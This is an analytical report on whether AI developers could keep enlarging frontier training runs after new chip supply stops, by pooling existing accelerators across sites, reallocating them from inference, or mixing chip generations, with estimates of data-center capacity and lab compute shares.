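# Pooling existing AI chips into larger training clusters after new supply stops

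## What a training run needs and what a supply cutoff changes

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Training a large model on a single chip would take thousands of years, so developers join many of them into a cluster, a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training run. Clusters used for frontier runs, those at or near the largest scale of their time, have grown because manufacturers kept delivering more and faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. Each year the leading systems had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast.

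A supply cutoff, in which new leading-edge accelerators stop arriving for any reason, would end both kinds of growth. The installed stock, meaning the accelerators already running in data centers, would stay in service. The question is whether frontier training runs could keep growing without more chips.

If the supply of new AI chips stopped, developers could still make training runs larger for a while, because no single run uses all the chips in the world or even all the chips of one company. The largest known cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, while forecasts had put shipments of Nvidia's H100 at 1.5 to 2 million for 2024 alone. Pooling means using more of these existing chips together on one run. In a 2024 forecast of how far training could scale by 2030, the research group Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run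 three times larger would make up for a little over nine months without new chips, and a run ten times larger would make up for about 20 months.

### The compute formula

Four quantities determine how much computation a run performs:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run uses for useful work. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large distributed runs. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they lose time waiting for memory and the network.

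Take 100,000 H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists the chip's peak speed at 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but an asterisk marks the figure. It assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic, and as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page spells out, the value halves without it. Ordinary "dense" training therefore has a ceiling of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. At 30 percent utilization:

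100,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same run in a 16-bit format, which halves the chip's speed, yields about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,000 H100s for 72 days in a 16-bit format. These figures imply a utilization of roughly 40 percent, well inside the usual range.

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The product of the first two terms of the formula is the same for any mix of chips that adds up to 100,000 H100e. In practice, different chips can fall short of their peak speed by different amounts.

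After a cutoff, the peak speed of each chip is fixed, but developers could still get more compute from each chip by raising utilization and training for longer. Raising utilization from 30 to 50 percent would multiply compute by 1.7. Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that runs would last two to nine months, and closer to nine if progress in hardware and software stalls, because a developer then loses less by committing to a run early. A cutoff is therefore a reason to train for longer. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would multiply compute by 2.7. At most, the two gains together would multiply compute by about 4.5, which equals one year of growth at the former trend, and a developer can make them only once. Better training methods would presumably keep appearing, and a team in the middle of a very long run cannot easily adopt them, which is why Epoch AI thought runs of more than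 a year unlikely.

The remaining factor is the number of chips in the run. Pooling increases that number but usually lowers utilization somewhat. A developer who doubles the chips while utilization falls from 40 to 30 percent gets 1.5 times the compute.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same step many times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a portion of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of one). In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradients, which indicate for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chips then repeat both passes on more text and add up the gradients until they have covered a whole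 batch, typically one to ten million tokens. Finally, an optimization algorithm uses the summed gradients to adjust the parameters.

When many chips share a batch, they must combine their gradients before the update so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. In synchronous training, the usual kind, no chip begins the next step until this is done, so one slow chip or site (a straggler) holds up all the others.

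*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports an Nvidia run of a model with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active for any one token, on 12,288 of the company's GB300 chips. The cluster sustained 13.0 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Each step processed about 100 million tokens, which takes six seconds or somewhat more by the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

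In the same experiments, going from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and growing the batch in proportion reduced the speed per chip by 2 percent. When the team doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 but kept the batch fixed, the speed per chip fell by 8 percent, because each chip had half as much work to do between synchronizations. Adding chips therefore slows each one only slightly, as long as the batch can grow with them. But past what researchers call the critical batch size, additional tokens in a batch improve the model less and less, and nobody outside the leading labs knows exactly where that point lies for those labs' models. A pool several times the size of today's clusters would come up against this limit even on a perfect network.

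### Three ways to divide the work

The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and training them on one chip would take far too long. Engineers therefore divide the work across many chips in three main ways.

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. They then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers held on many chips and gives each chip the total. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. The first group of chips holds the first layers and passes its activations, the intermediate results, to the group with the next layers. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication within a layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue.

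Avesani and colleagues calculated the traffic each method produces across eight chips for a small model of 128 million parameters, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Method | What the chips send | How often | Size of each transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all parameters | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward and gradients back, between neighboring stages | Once each way per portion of text | 50 MB |
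| Tensor parallelism | Activations, among all chips in the group | Four times per layer: every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass, every 3 in the backward pass | 50 MB |

Distance slows some of these methods much more than others. Light in optical fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, according to Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories*, so a signal and its reply take one millisecond between sites 100 kilometers apart. If a tensor-parallel group were split across those sites, one round trip would use up two thirds of the 1.5 milliseconds between exchanges. The chips could do little else while they waited, because the next multiplication needs the result of the last. A millisecond is negligible in a six-second step with a single gradient exchange, and the chips can also start sending the first gradients while they are still computing the rest.

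Data parallelism is difficult across sites because of the volume of data it sends. The gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 4 terabytes in a 16-bit format. Thousands of links share that load inside a cluster, but between two sites all of it has to cross the long-distance fiber at every step. Newer methods reduce the load by synchronizing less often or sending less data.

To save memory, many developers no longer keep a full copy of the parameters on each chip. They spread one copy over a group of chips, and each chip fetches the missing parts just before it needs them. This method, called fully sharded data parallelism, moves about 1.5 times as much data as plain data parallelism, and much of it moves with every portion of text instead of once per step, so it works poorly over long distances. Fan and colleagues kept the fetching for layers that every token passes through inside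 groups of 64 closely connected chips. They spread the model's experts, specialized blocks of which each token uses only a few, over several such groups. Fetching the experts' parameters therefore used the slower network between groups even within one copy of the model, and the chips had to request them well in advance to hide the delay. A data-parallel run across several sites would have to keep at least one whole copy of the model at each site, do all such fetching within the site, and send only gradients over the long-distance fiber.

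Pipeline parallelism is the other candidate for long distances. *GeoPipe* (2025), a framework for training across data centers, uses it because each stage sends a predictable amount of data to just one neighbor, and does so far less often than in tensor parallelism. But the next stage cannot start until the data arrive, so network delays leave chips idle unless engineers can schedule other work while they wait. Uneven stages waste time even within one building. In one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, the last stage had 20 percent more computing to do than average, and the first stage spent 29 percent of each step on transfers and waiting. With perfectly balanced stages, idle time would have been 4.5 percent.

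Large runs combine all of these methods. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), Meta used 16,384 GPUs in the final stage of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 16-way context parallelism, which splits long documents among chips. Each copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 chips, and eight copies ran in parallel. The natural way to split such a run across sites is to keep each copy at a single site, so Meta could have used at most eight sites without changing how each copy was divided among chips.

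### Three levels of network

The physical network has corresponding levels. The scale-up network joins accelerators within a server, rack or pod. Nvidia's is called NVLink, and it connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each on the machines that Fan and colleagues used. H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs. The scale-out network consists of the switches, network cards and cables that join racks into a cluster within a site. On the same machines it offers a nominal 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, a ninth of the NVLink speed. Because the scale-out network is slower, engineers usually keep tensor-parallel groups inside one server and send data and pipeline traffic over the network between servers. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), which deals with training on more than 9,600 GPUs, follows this practice.

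The third level is inter-site links, the long-distance fiber connections between sites working on the same run. Nvidia sells equipment for them under the label "scale-across", which it applies to any link over 500 meters. That includes links between buildings on one campus, which for most purposes count as a single site. Inter-site links have no standard speed per chip, because the speed depends on how much fiber and equipment the operator installs and how many chips share it.

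### Routes to pooling and what the cutoff includes

A developer who wants a larger run without new chips can move accelerators from several sites to one. This keeps all traffic on the scale-up and scale-out networks, but the receiving site must have enough electricity, cooling and switches for the additional hardware. The developer can instead leave the chips where they already have power and link the sites by fiber. Pilz and colleagues expected companies to link sites even while new chips were still arriving, because single sites were running short of electricity. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023.

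The third option is to take accelerators away from other work, above all from inference, the running of finished models for users. This doesn't require moving chips or, if they already share a cluster, laying new fiber. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast had about 80 percent of a lab's compute going to training, but that figure depended on growth. It combined a rule of thumb that training a model and serving it should get similar resources with the assumption that training compute quadruples every year. Under that growth, the model in service is always much smaller than the one in training. Without growth, the same reasoning gives training about half of the compute. A cutoff would therefore tend to leave more chips in inference, and developers would lose more revenue by moving them to training.

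If the cutoff began at the foundries, it could stop the supply of new switches and network cards as well as accelerators. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of Nvidia's chips, also produced about 95 percent of the wafers for Broadcom, a leading designer of switch chips, in fiscal 2025, according to a company profile on Medici List. It makes sense to separate the case in which only accelerators stop from a harsher one in which developers must also build the larger cluster from network chips they already have. Operators could reassign some of that equipment, since Nvidia's current Ethernet switches and network cards work both within a site and between sites, but this would take it away from whatever it was connecting before.

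The number of usable chips would keep rising for a while after the last delivery, as accelerators that had arrived but were not yet running entered service. It would then shrink as chips aged and failed. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales-based totals because recent deliveries far outnumber old chips, but that argument weakens with every year without deliveries. Chip losses would reduce the number available to all three levers alike.

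## How much of the installed stock already sits in the largest sites

In November 2026 the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, held about 4 percent of all running AI compute, and the five largest sites together held about 13 percent. No company publishes a full inventory, so both figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and chip sales. They also depend on what counts as one site and on how long new chips take to enter service. Still, on any reasonable count, most of the installed stock is outside the few sites that could host the largest single-site training runs.

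### The largest sites

The most useful public record of large AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, which treats nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one site. As a rule of thumb, they stand less than 10 kilometers apart. These were the five largest in November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Users | Compute (H100e) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
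| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Cursor is a coding tool. The five sites total 4.85 million H100e and 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute. Amazon's Trainium chips there provide about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,240 at Abilene.

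In September 2024, xAI's first Colossus held the record for compute at a single site, with 100,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, that record has doubled about every seven months since the site opened. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled only every ten months. Compute has grown faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. After a cutoff, an owner could still add power to a site, but its compute would grow only if the owner brought in chips from elsewhere.

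Even with normal deliveries, no site would have passed the present size of Colossus 2 before October 2027, when Google's Goodnight data center would have reached 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's projections from June 2026.

### The world total

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock more than doubled by November 2026. Dividing the top five sites' capacity in that month by the 2025 total would therefore put their share of the world's compute at 24 percent, almost twice the correct figure.

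If quarterly sales keep growing at their recent rate, the cumulative total would pass 40 million H100e at the end of September 2026 and reach about 48 million in late November. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, while the vendor figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter. Starting from the midpoint of 4.25 million, that growth would bring sales of 5.3, 6.7, 8.5 and 10.6 million H100e in the four quarters of 2026.

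Other evidence is roughly consistent with this projection. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would grow to 42 million a year later. Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about double Voronoi's figure of 976,000 for the end of 2025. That doubling over three quarters matches the trend, but nearly all of the growth came in the third quarter, so a smooth projection overstates how many TPUs had arrived by the summer. Epoch AI's forecast is higher than the projection. In May, it expected the stock to grow about threefold in 2026, as it had in 2025, which would mean 60 million H100e by the end of the year instead of the 51 million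 projected above.

The sales figures are also uncertain. For most chips, Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals reach about 1.5-fold in either direction, and past revisions have been large. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent in January 2026. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's own disclosures into account. Such revisions tend to change the world total by a smaller percentage. A Trainium2 chip counts for about two thirds of an H100, so the March cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of 20 million.

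Chips also have to be installed after they are sold. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, said in May 2025 that installing hardware took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI uses a delay of one quarter between sale and operation as its reference case and two quarters as an alternative. With a one-quarter delay, the chips running in late November 2026 are those sold by late August, about 38 million H100e. With a two-quarter delay, about 30 million H100e are running.

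If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 10 million H100e would be sold but not yet running on the day deliveries stopped, twice the combined total at the five largest sites. Owners could install some of these chips at sites they wanted to enlarge without first dismantling anything.

### The share in the largest sites

For the smaller sites, the best public source is Epoch AI's June 2026 site-by-site history, which also projects later capacity. Apart from the five largest, 25 sites on the list had about 100,000 H100e or more, or were projected to by the end of November. They add up to 5.6 million H100e. One of them, Alibaba's Zhangbei, is in China. This count excludes the QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Epoch AI projected would reach 990,000 H100e by mid-November, because a site that large would have been in the November top five and it was not.

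Dividing the totals by the three figures for the world stock gives these shares:

| Sites counted | Compute (H100e) | Of all chips sold (48 million) | Of running chips, one-quarter delay (38 million) | Of running chips, two-quarter delay (30 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Five largest | 4.9 million | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Nine above 300,000 | 6.6 million | 14% | 17% | 22% |
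| Thirty of about 100,000 or more | 10.5 million | 22% | 28% | 35% |

The threshold affects the share much more than the delay does. Going from one site to thirty multiplies the share by seven, while going from no delay to a two-quarter delay multiplies it by 1.6.

The last two rows depend partly on construction plans, which can fall behind schedule. Meta's Prometheus was on course to reach 1 million H100e by October but had reached only 770,000 in November. If the smaller sites had added nothing after early June, only 20 of them would pass the threshold of 100,000, and the 28 percent share would fall to 23 percent.

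The share of compute in the largest sites also depends on how a site's boundaries are drawn. Google has data centers in Omaha, in neighboring Papillion, and in Council Bluffs, just across the Missouri River. Epoch AI lists them separately, at about 140,000, 80,000 and 160,000 H100e. Counted as one site, they would hold about 380,000 H100e and rank among the ten largest in the world. Google owns more AI compute than any other company but has no site in the top five, because it has spread its chips over many medium-sized sites.

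Large sites probably hold a larger share of compute than the table suggests, because the June list was incomplete. It had fewer than 60 sites, while Epoch AI covered 99 by November, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the covered sites held 46 percent of the world's running AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate was 26 percent in March and 44 percent in September, when the list covered 86 sites. Much of that rise came from adding data centers to the list, so it isn't evidence that compute was moving into larger sites.

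If 99 known sites hold 46 percent of the world's compute, the 99 largest sites must hold at least that much, because any larger site missing from the list would replace a smaller one on it. The 46 percent figure is an estimate, however, and at the low end of its interval the minimum share drops to 30 percent.

The largest site's share of the world's installed stock has changed little. At the end of 2025, the largest site was New Carlisle, with 470,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the 16 million then running. Eleven months later, the largest site had 4 percent. Because the largest site and the world stock have grown at similar rates, the stock elsewhere has remained 25 to 35 times as large as the largest site.

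### How analysts estimate the size of a site

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organizations' databases, and sometimes notices one while looking for another. In satellite images, rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Air-quality permits often list the number and capacity of the generators, which gives a second estimate of the site's power.

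The main method estimates a site's IT power from its cooling, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, and a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products converts these into cooling capacity. They then divide by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies, to get the IT power. For Google's Omaha site, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers with two fans each. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity.

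Estimating the number of chips from the power involves more guesswork. If the chip type is not public, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment, and converts the result into H100e.

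Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that factor alone gives a range of 1.05 to 2.07 million H100e, or 3 to 5 percent of the running stock. The evidence is firmer for some sites, such as Abilene, where six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and Epoch AI settled on 147. Errors can also be much larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

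### A site is not necessarily a cluster

The site figures count the hardware in one place, but that hardware may not all be usable for a single training run. Epoch AI notes that a site's buildings may or may not share a network. At 147 megawatts per building, Abilene's total corresponds to about eight buildings with some 127,000 H100e each. If the network connected only the chips within each building, the largest cluster there would be about an eighth of the site.

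Several companies may also share a site. SpaceXAI uses part of Colossus 2 and rents part of it to Anthropic, and OpenAI and Microsoft both use Fairwater Atlanta. So the world's largest cluster may be well below 1.5 million H100e. If so, even the owner of the largest site could enlarge its training runs without moving chips or laying cable to another city, but it would need enough switches to connect the buildings and tenants willing to give up their share.

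### Ownership and use

Ownership of AI chips is far more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These companies, known as hyperscalers, use some of their chips for their own AI labs and some for products such as search and advertising. All except Meta also rent chips to other companies. According to Epoch AI, it is unclear which use takes the most compute.

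The companies that train frontier models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, counting everything a lab runs for research, training and inference:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
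| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the running stock with a one-quarter delay and about half with a two-quarter delay. The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not say how they divide chips among the labs, cloud customers and other products.

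At the end of 2025, a lab limited to its own chips could have gained far less from pooling than the world's total stock suggests. New Carlisle, Anthropic's largest site, supplied about 40 percent of the company's compute, so a training run on its whole fleet would have had 2.5 times the chips of that site. SpaceXAI had about 90 percent of its compute split evenly between the two Colossus sites, so a run on its whole fleet would have had 2.2 times the chips of its largest site. OpenAI was more spread out. Its total was seven times the 250,000 H100e then running at Abilene and nearly five times the 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft.

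These proportions have since shifted. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI expected both companies to increase their share of the world's compute. The more of the stock the leading labs already use, the less they could gain by taking over everyone else's chips.

### What lies outside the large sites

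If the 99 known sites hold 46 percent of 38 million H100e, about 20 million H100e are elsewhere. Some of these are surely in large data centers missing from the list, because Epoch AI mostly covers sites in the United States that opened in 2024 or later. Its cooling method also does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no fans visible from above. Epoch AI also expects that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

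A large part of the stock serves cloud customers, often from regional data centers that also handle ordinary computing. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Outside analysts quoted by Epoch AI thought Meta's chips were split about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders in mid-2025. Epoch AI considers recommenders highly lucrative for Meta and Google, so diverting their chips to training would be expensive even where it was technically easy.

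There are many small clusters, but they add little to the total. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 8,192 H100s at the Indian cloud company Yotta, 1,456 in the French supercomputer Jean Zay, 1,328 in an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo and 320 in a Singaporean system. These total about 11,300, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2. Frontier developers also have small clusters. SpaceXAI's site in Atlanta holds 11,000 H100s and 1,448 of the older A100s, according to data from Globaia.

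The oldest chips add less computing power than the same number of newer ones. The sales data in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* show about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023. Each counts for about a third of an H100, so together they equal 280,000 H100e, a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Google's 2.3 million TPU v5e chips equal about 450,000 H100e.

The next generation matters more. Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s, a version with more memory, by the end of 2024. If nearly all still work, they amount to almost a tenth of the running stock and more than twice Colossus 2. Few of them appear in public records. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) could trace 460,904 chips of this generation to known systems, about 13 percent of the sales to the end of 2024. Only the owners and operators know where most of the others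 are.

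## Training one model on several chip generations

A developer who pools existing chips will rarely find enough of one kind. H100s and H200s make up almost a tenth of the running stock, and much of the rest is newer and faster. Training software is normally designed for identical chips and gives each the same amount of work, so in a mixed cluster the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish. Giving the faster chips more work can recover most of the lost speed, but researchers have tested this on clusters far smaller than a frontier developer would use.

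### The straggler formula

In synchronous training, a step ends when the last chip finishes:

step time = the largest value, over all chips, of (work assigned to the chip ÷ speed of the chip)

Suppose half the chips in a cluster are H100s with a speed of 1 and the other half are 2.5 times as fast, slightly more than the 2.3 H100e of a TPUv7. If every chip gets one unit of work, the fast chips finish after 0.4 units of time and sit idle until the H100s finish at 1.0. The cluster then averages 1 unit of work per chip per unit of time, as if all its chips were H100s. If each H100 gets one unit and each fast chip gets 2.5, they all finish together, and the average rises to (1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75. No other split does better, because this one keeps every chip busy the whole time.

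The developer could also leave the H100s out. The fast chips alone would complete an average of 1.25 units per chip, counting the idle H100s. Adding the H100s makes the run 20 percent slower than that if every chip gets an equal share of the work, but up to 40 percent faster if each chip's share is proportional to its speed. If the mixed cluster reaches less than 71 percent of its ideal speed, the developer does better without the H100s.

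A pipeline loses further time while it fills and empties. Engineers cut the batch into microbatches, small portions that move through the stages one after another, and the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch arrives. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, a system for chips from several vendors, estimated the length of a step as follows:

step time = the largest value, over all stages, of (b × t + u + α × the sum of t for all other stages)

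Here b is the number of microbatches, t is the time a stage takes to process one, and u is the time it takes to update its parameters. The factor α is 1 for the usual schedule and 0 for schedules that fill the gaps with other work. With four equal stages, t = 1 and u = 0, eight microbatches take 8 + 3 = 11 units of time, and each stage is idle for 27 percent of that time. With 32 microbatches, the idle share falls to 9 percent. A mixed pipeline therefore needs balanced stages and many microbatches.

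### What keeps a mixed cluster below its ideal speed

These formulas use the speed a chip reaches on the model being trained, and peak speed can be a poor predictor of it. The fastest of Tang and colleagues' four chips had more than 1.5 times the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. It processed 99.5 tokens per second on a model with 100 billion parameters, while a chip with a lower peak speed than the A100 but 64 gigabytes of memory processed 143.7. To fit the model, the 32-gigabyte chip had to keep some of its data in the server's main memory and split each layer eight ways.

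Memory also limits how much work a fast chip can take on. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025), a system for mixed Nvidia clusters, combined H100s with A100s. The H100s were about three times as fast but had only 15 percent more memory, so they couldn't hold three times as many layers.

Slow links between servers are a further constraint. In the same cluster, the links inside a server were more than 35 times as fast as those between servers. An earlier system, Cephalo, spread every layer over all the GPUs and reached only 20 to 23 percent of their peak speed. Zorse sent only pipeline traffic between servers and reached 52 to 63 percent. (Both figures are for hardware utilization, which normally includes calculations that chips repeat to save memory, so they run higher than the utilization in the compute formula.)

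Older chips also lack the newest number formats. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and 4-bit with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. An A100 has to do the same training work in 16 bits, where its peak speed is about a third of an H100's in 16 bits and a sixth of an H100's in 8 bits. Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8. If the fast chips in the example switched to 4-bit arithmetic and became five times as fast as the H100s, the H100s could add at most 20 percent to the run's speed. The mixed cluster would then have to reach 83 percent of its ideal speed to match the fast chips alone.

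Software widens the gap further for some parts of a model. FlashAttention is a widely used program for attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. Its second version needs an A100-generation chip or newer, and its third uses features that arrived with the H100. In *HeterMoE*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Nvidia's V100, which is two generations older than the A40. The V100 ran a model's experts at 80 percent of the A40's speed, but the A40 was 3.7 times as fast at attention over sequences of 64,000 tokens.

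Most systems can only assign whole layers to each pipeline stage. If a slow stage has one layer and the next stage is 2.5 times as fast, the fast stage can take two layers and idle for a fifth of the time, or take three and make the slow stage wait. Giving them two and five layers would balance them exactly, but a model with a few dozen layers split over many stages allows few such splits.

### Ways to divide the work unevenly

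Standard training software makes uneven splits hard to specify. *Hetu v2* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers usually write one program as if for a single chip, and the software divides the data and the model evenly among all the chips. The operations that combine results also require every chip to contribute in the same way. Systems for mixed clusters have to relax these rules.

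The simplest change is to divide each batch unevenly. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, and the faster groups process more text. The software must then weight each group's gradients by the amount of text it processed, so that every token counts equally in the update. *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with eight GPUs of three types, arranged in two groups. One group processes 14 of the 24 sequences in each batch and the other processes 10, and their estimated times differ by only 7 percent.

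In a pipeline, engineers can instead give the faster chips more layers. The order of the stages matters too, because early stages must store intermediate results for more microbatches at once. Tang and colleagues therefore put the chips with the most memory first. In *TANGRAM*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) found that a step on a mix of H100s and A100s took 23 seconds with their preferred plan and 54 seconds with the A100s, which had less memory, at the front.

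Each group of chips can also use its own form of parallelism. A server with fast internal links can split single layers among its chips, while a server with slow links can assign whole layers to each chip in a pipeline. Different servers then hold the gradients for one layer in pieces of different sizes, so HexiScale cuts the larger pieces to match the smallest before combining them. When Yan and colleagues turned off this flexibility, training slowed by 15 percent on average and up to 23 percent.

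Zorse makes room for uneven shares by dividing each stage into several small ones and keeping only two in a GPU's memory at a time, the current one and the next. The rest stay in the server's main memory. At its maximum setting, this reduced GPU memory use by 40 percent and speed by 20 percent on uniform clusters. The slowdown can be worthwhile on a mixed cluster, because fast chips can then take the larger share of layers that suits their speed.

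HeterMoE goes further by splitting each layer, with attention on the new chips and the experts on the old ones, which still run them fairly well. While the old chips process the experts for one microbatch, the new chips compute attention for another. If the new chips are still idle part of the time, they also run some of the experts. Every token has to travel between old and new chips twice per layer in each pass, so both must be in one cluster with fast links. On rented servers with 20-gigabit-per-second connections, communication took up to 70 percent of the training time, and Wu and colleagues simulated a network ten times as fast for those tests. HeterMoE could help a developer who moves old and new chips into one building, but it would not work between distant sites.

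### Results on mixed Nvidia clusters

For pooling, the most useful comparison is between a mixed cluster and a uniform one with the same total peak speed. Yan and colleagues trained models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on 32 to 56 GPUs, including gaming cards and the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. On average, the mixed clusters ran at 0.83 times the speed of uniform A800 clusters with similar peak speed, and the best mixed cluster was as fast as the uniform ones. Both kinds of cluster used ordinary Ethernet between servers. Uniform clusters with a faster network were much faster, but the comparison included no mixed cluster with that network.

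A pool that reached 83 percent of the ideal in the earlier example would complete 1.45 units per chip instead of 1.75. The H100s would then add 16 percent, rather than 40 percent, to what the fast chips could do alone. If the fast chips used 4-bit arithmetic, the H100s would add nothing.

A frontier developer might do better than 83 percent, because the mixed clusters had less total memory than the uniform ones and their servers exchanged data at only 5.6 gigabits per second, less than a hundredth of what each GPU gets in the Nvidia cluster that Fan and colleagues used. But training on more GPUs would tend to lower the figure. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, an eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 GPUs multiplied the speed by only 4.3.

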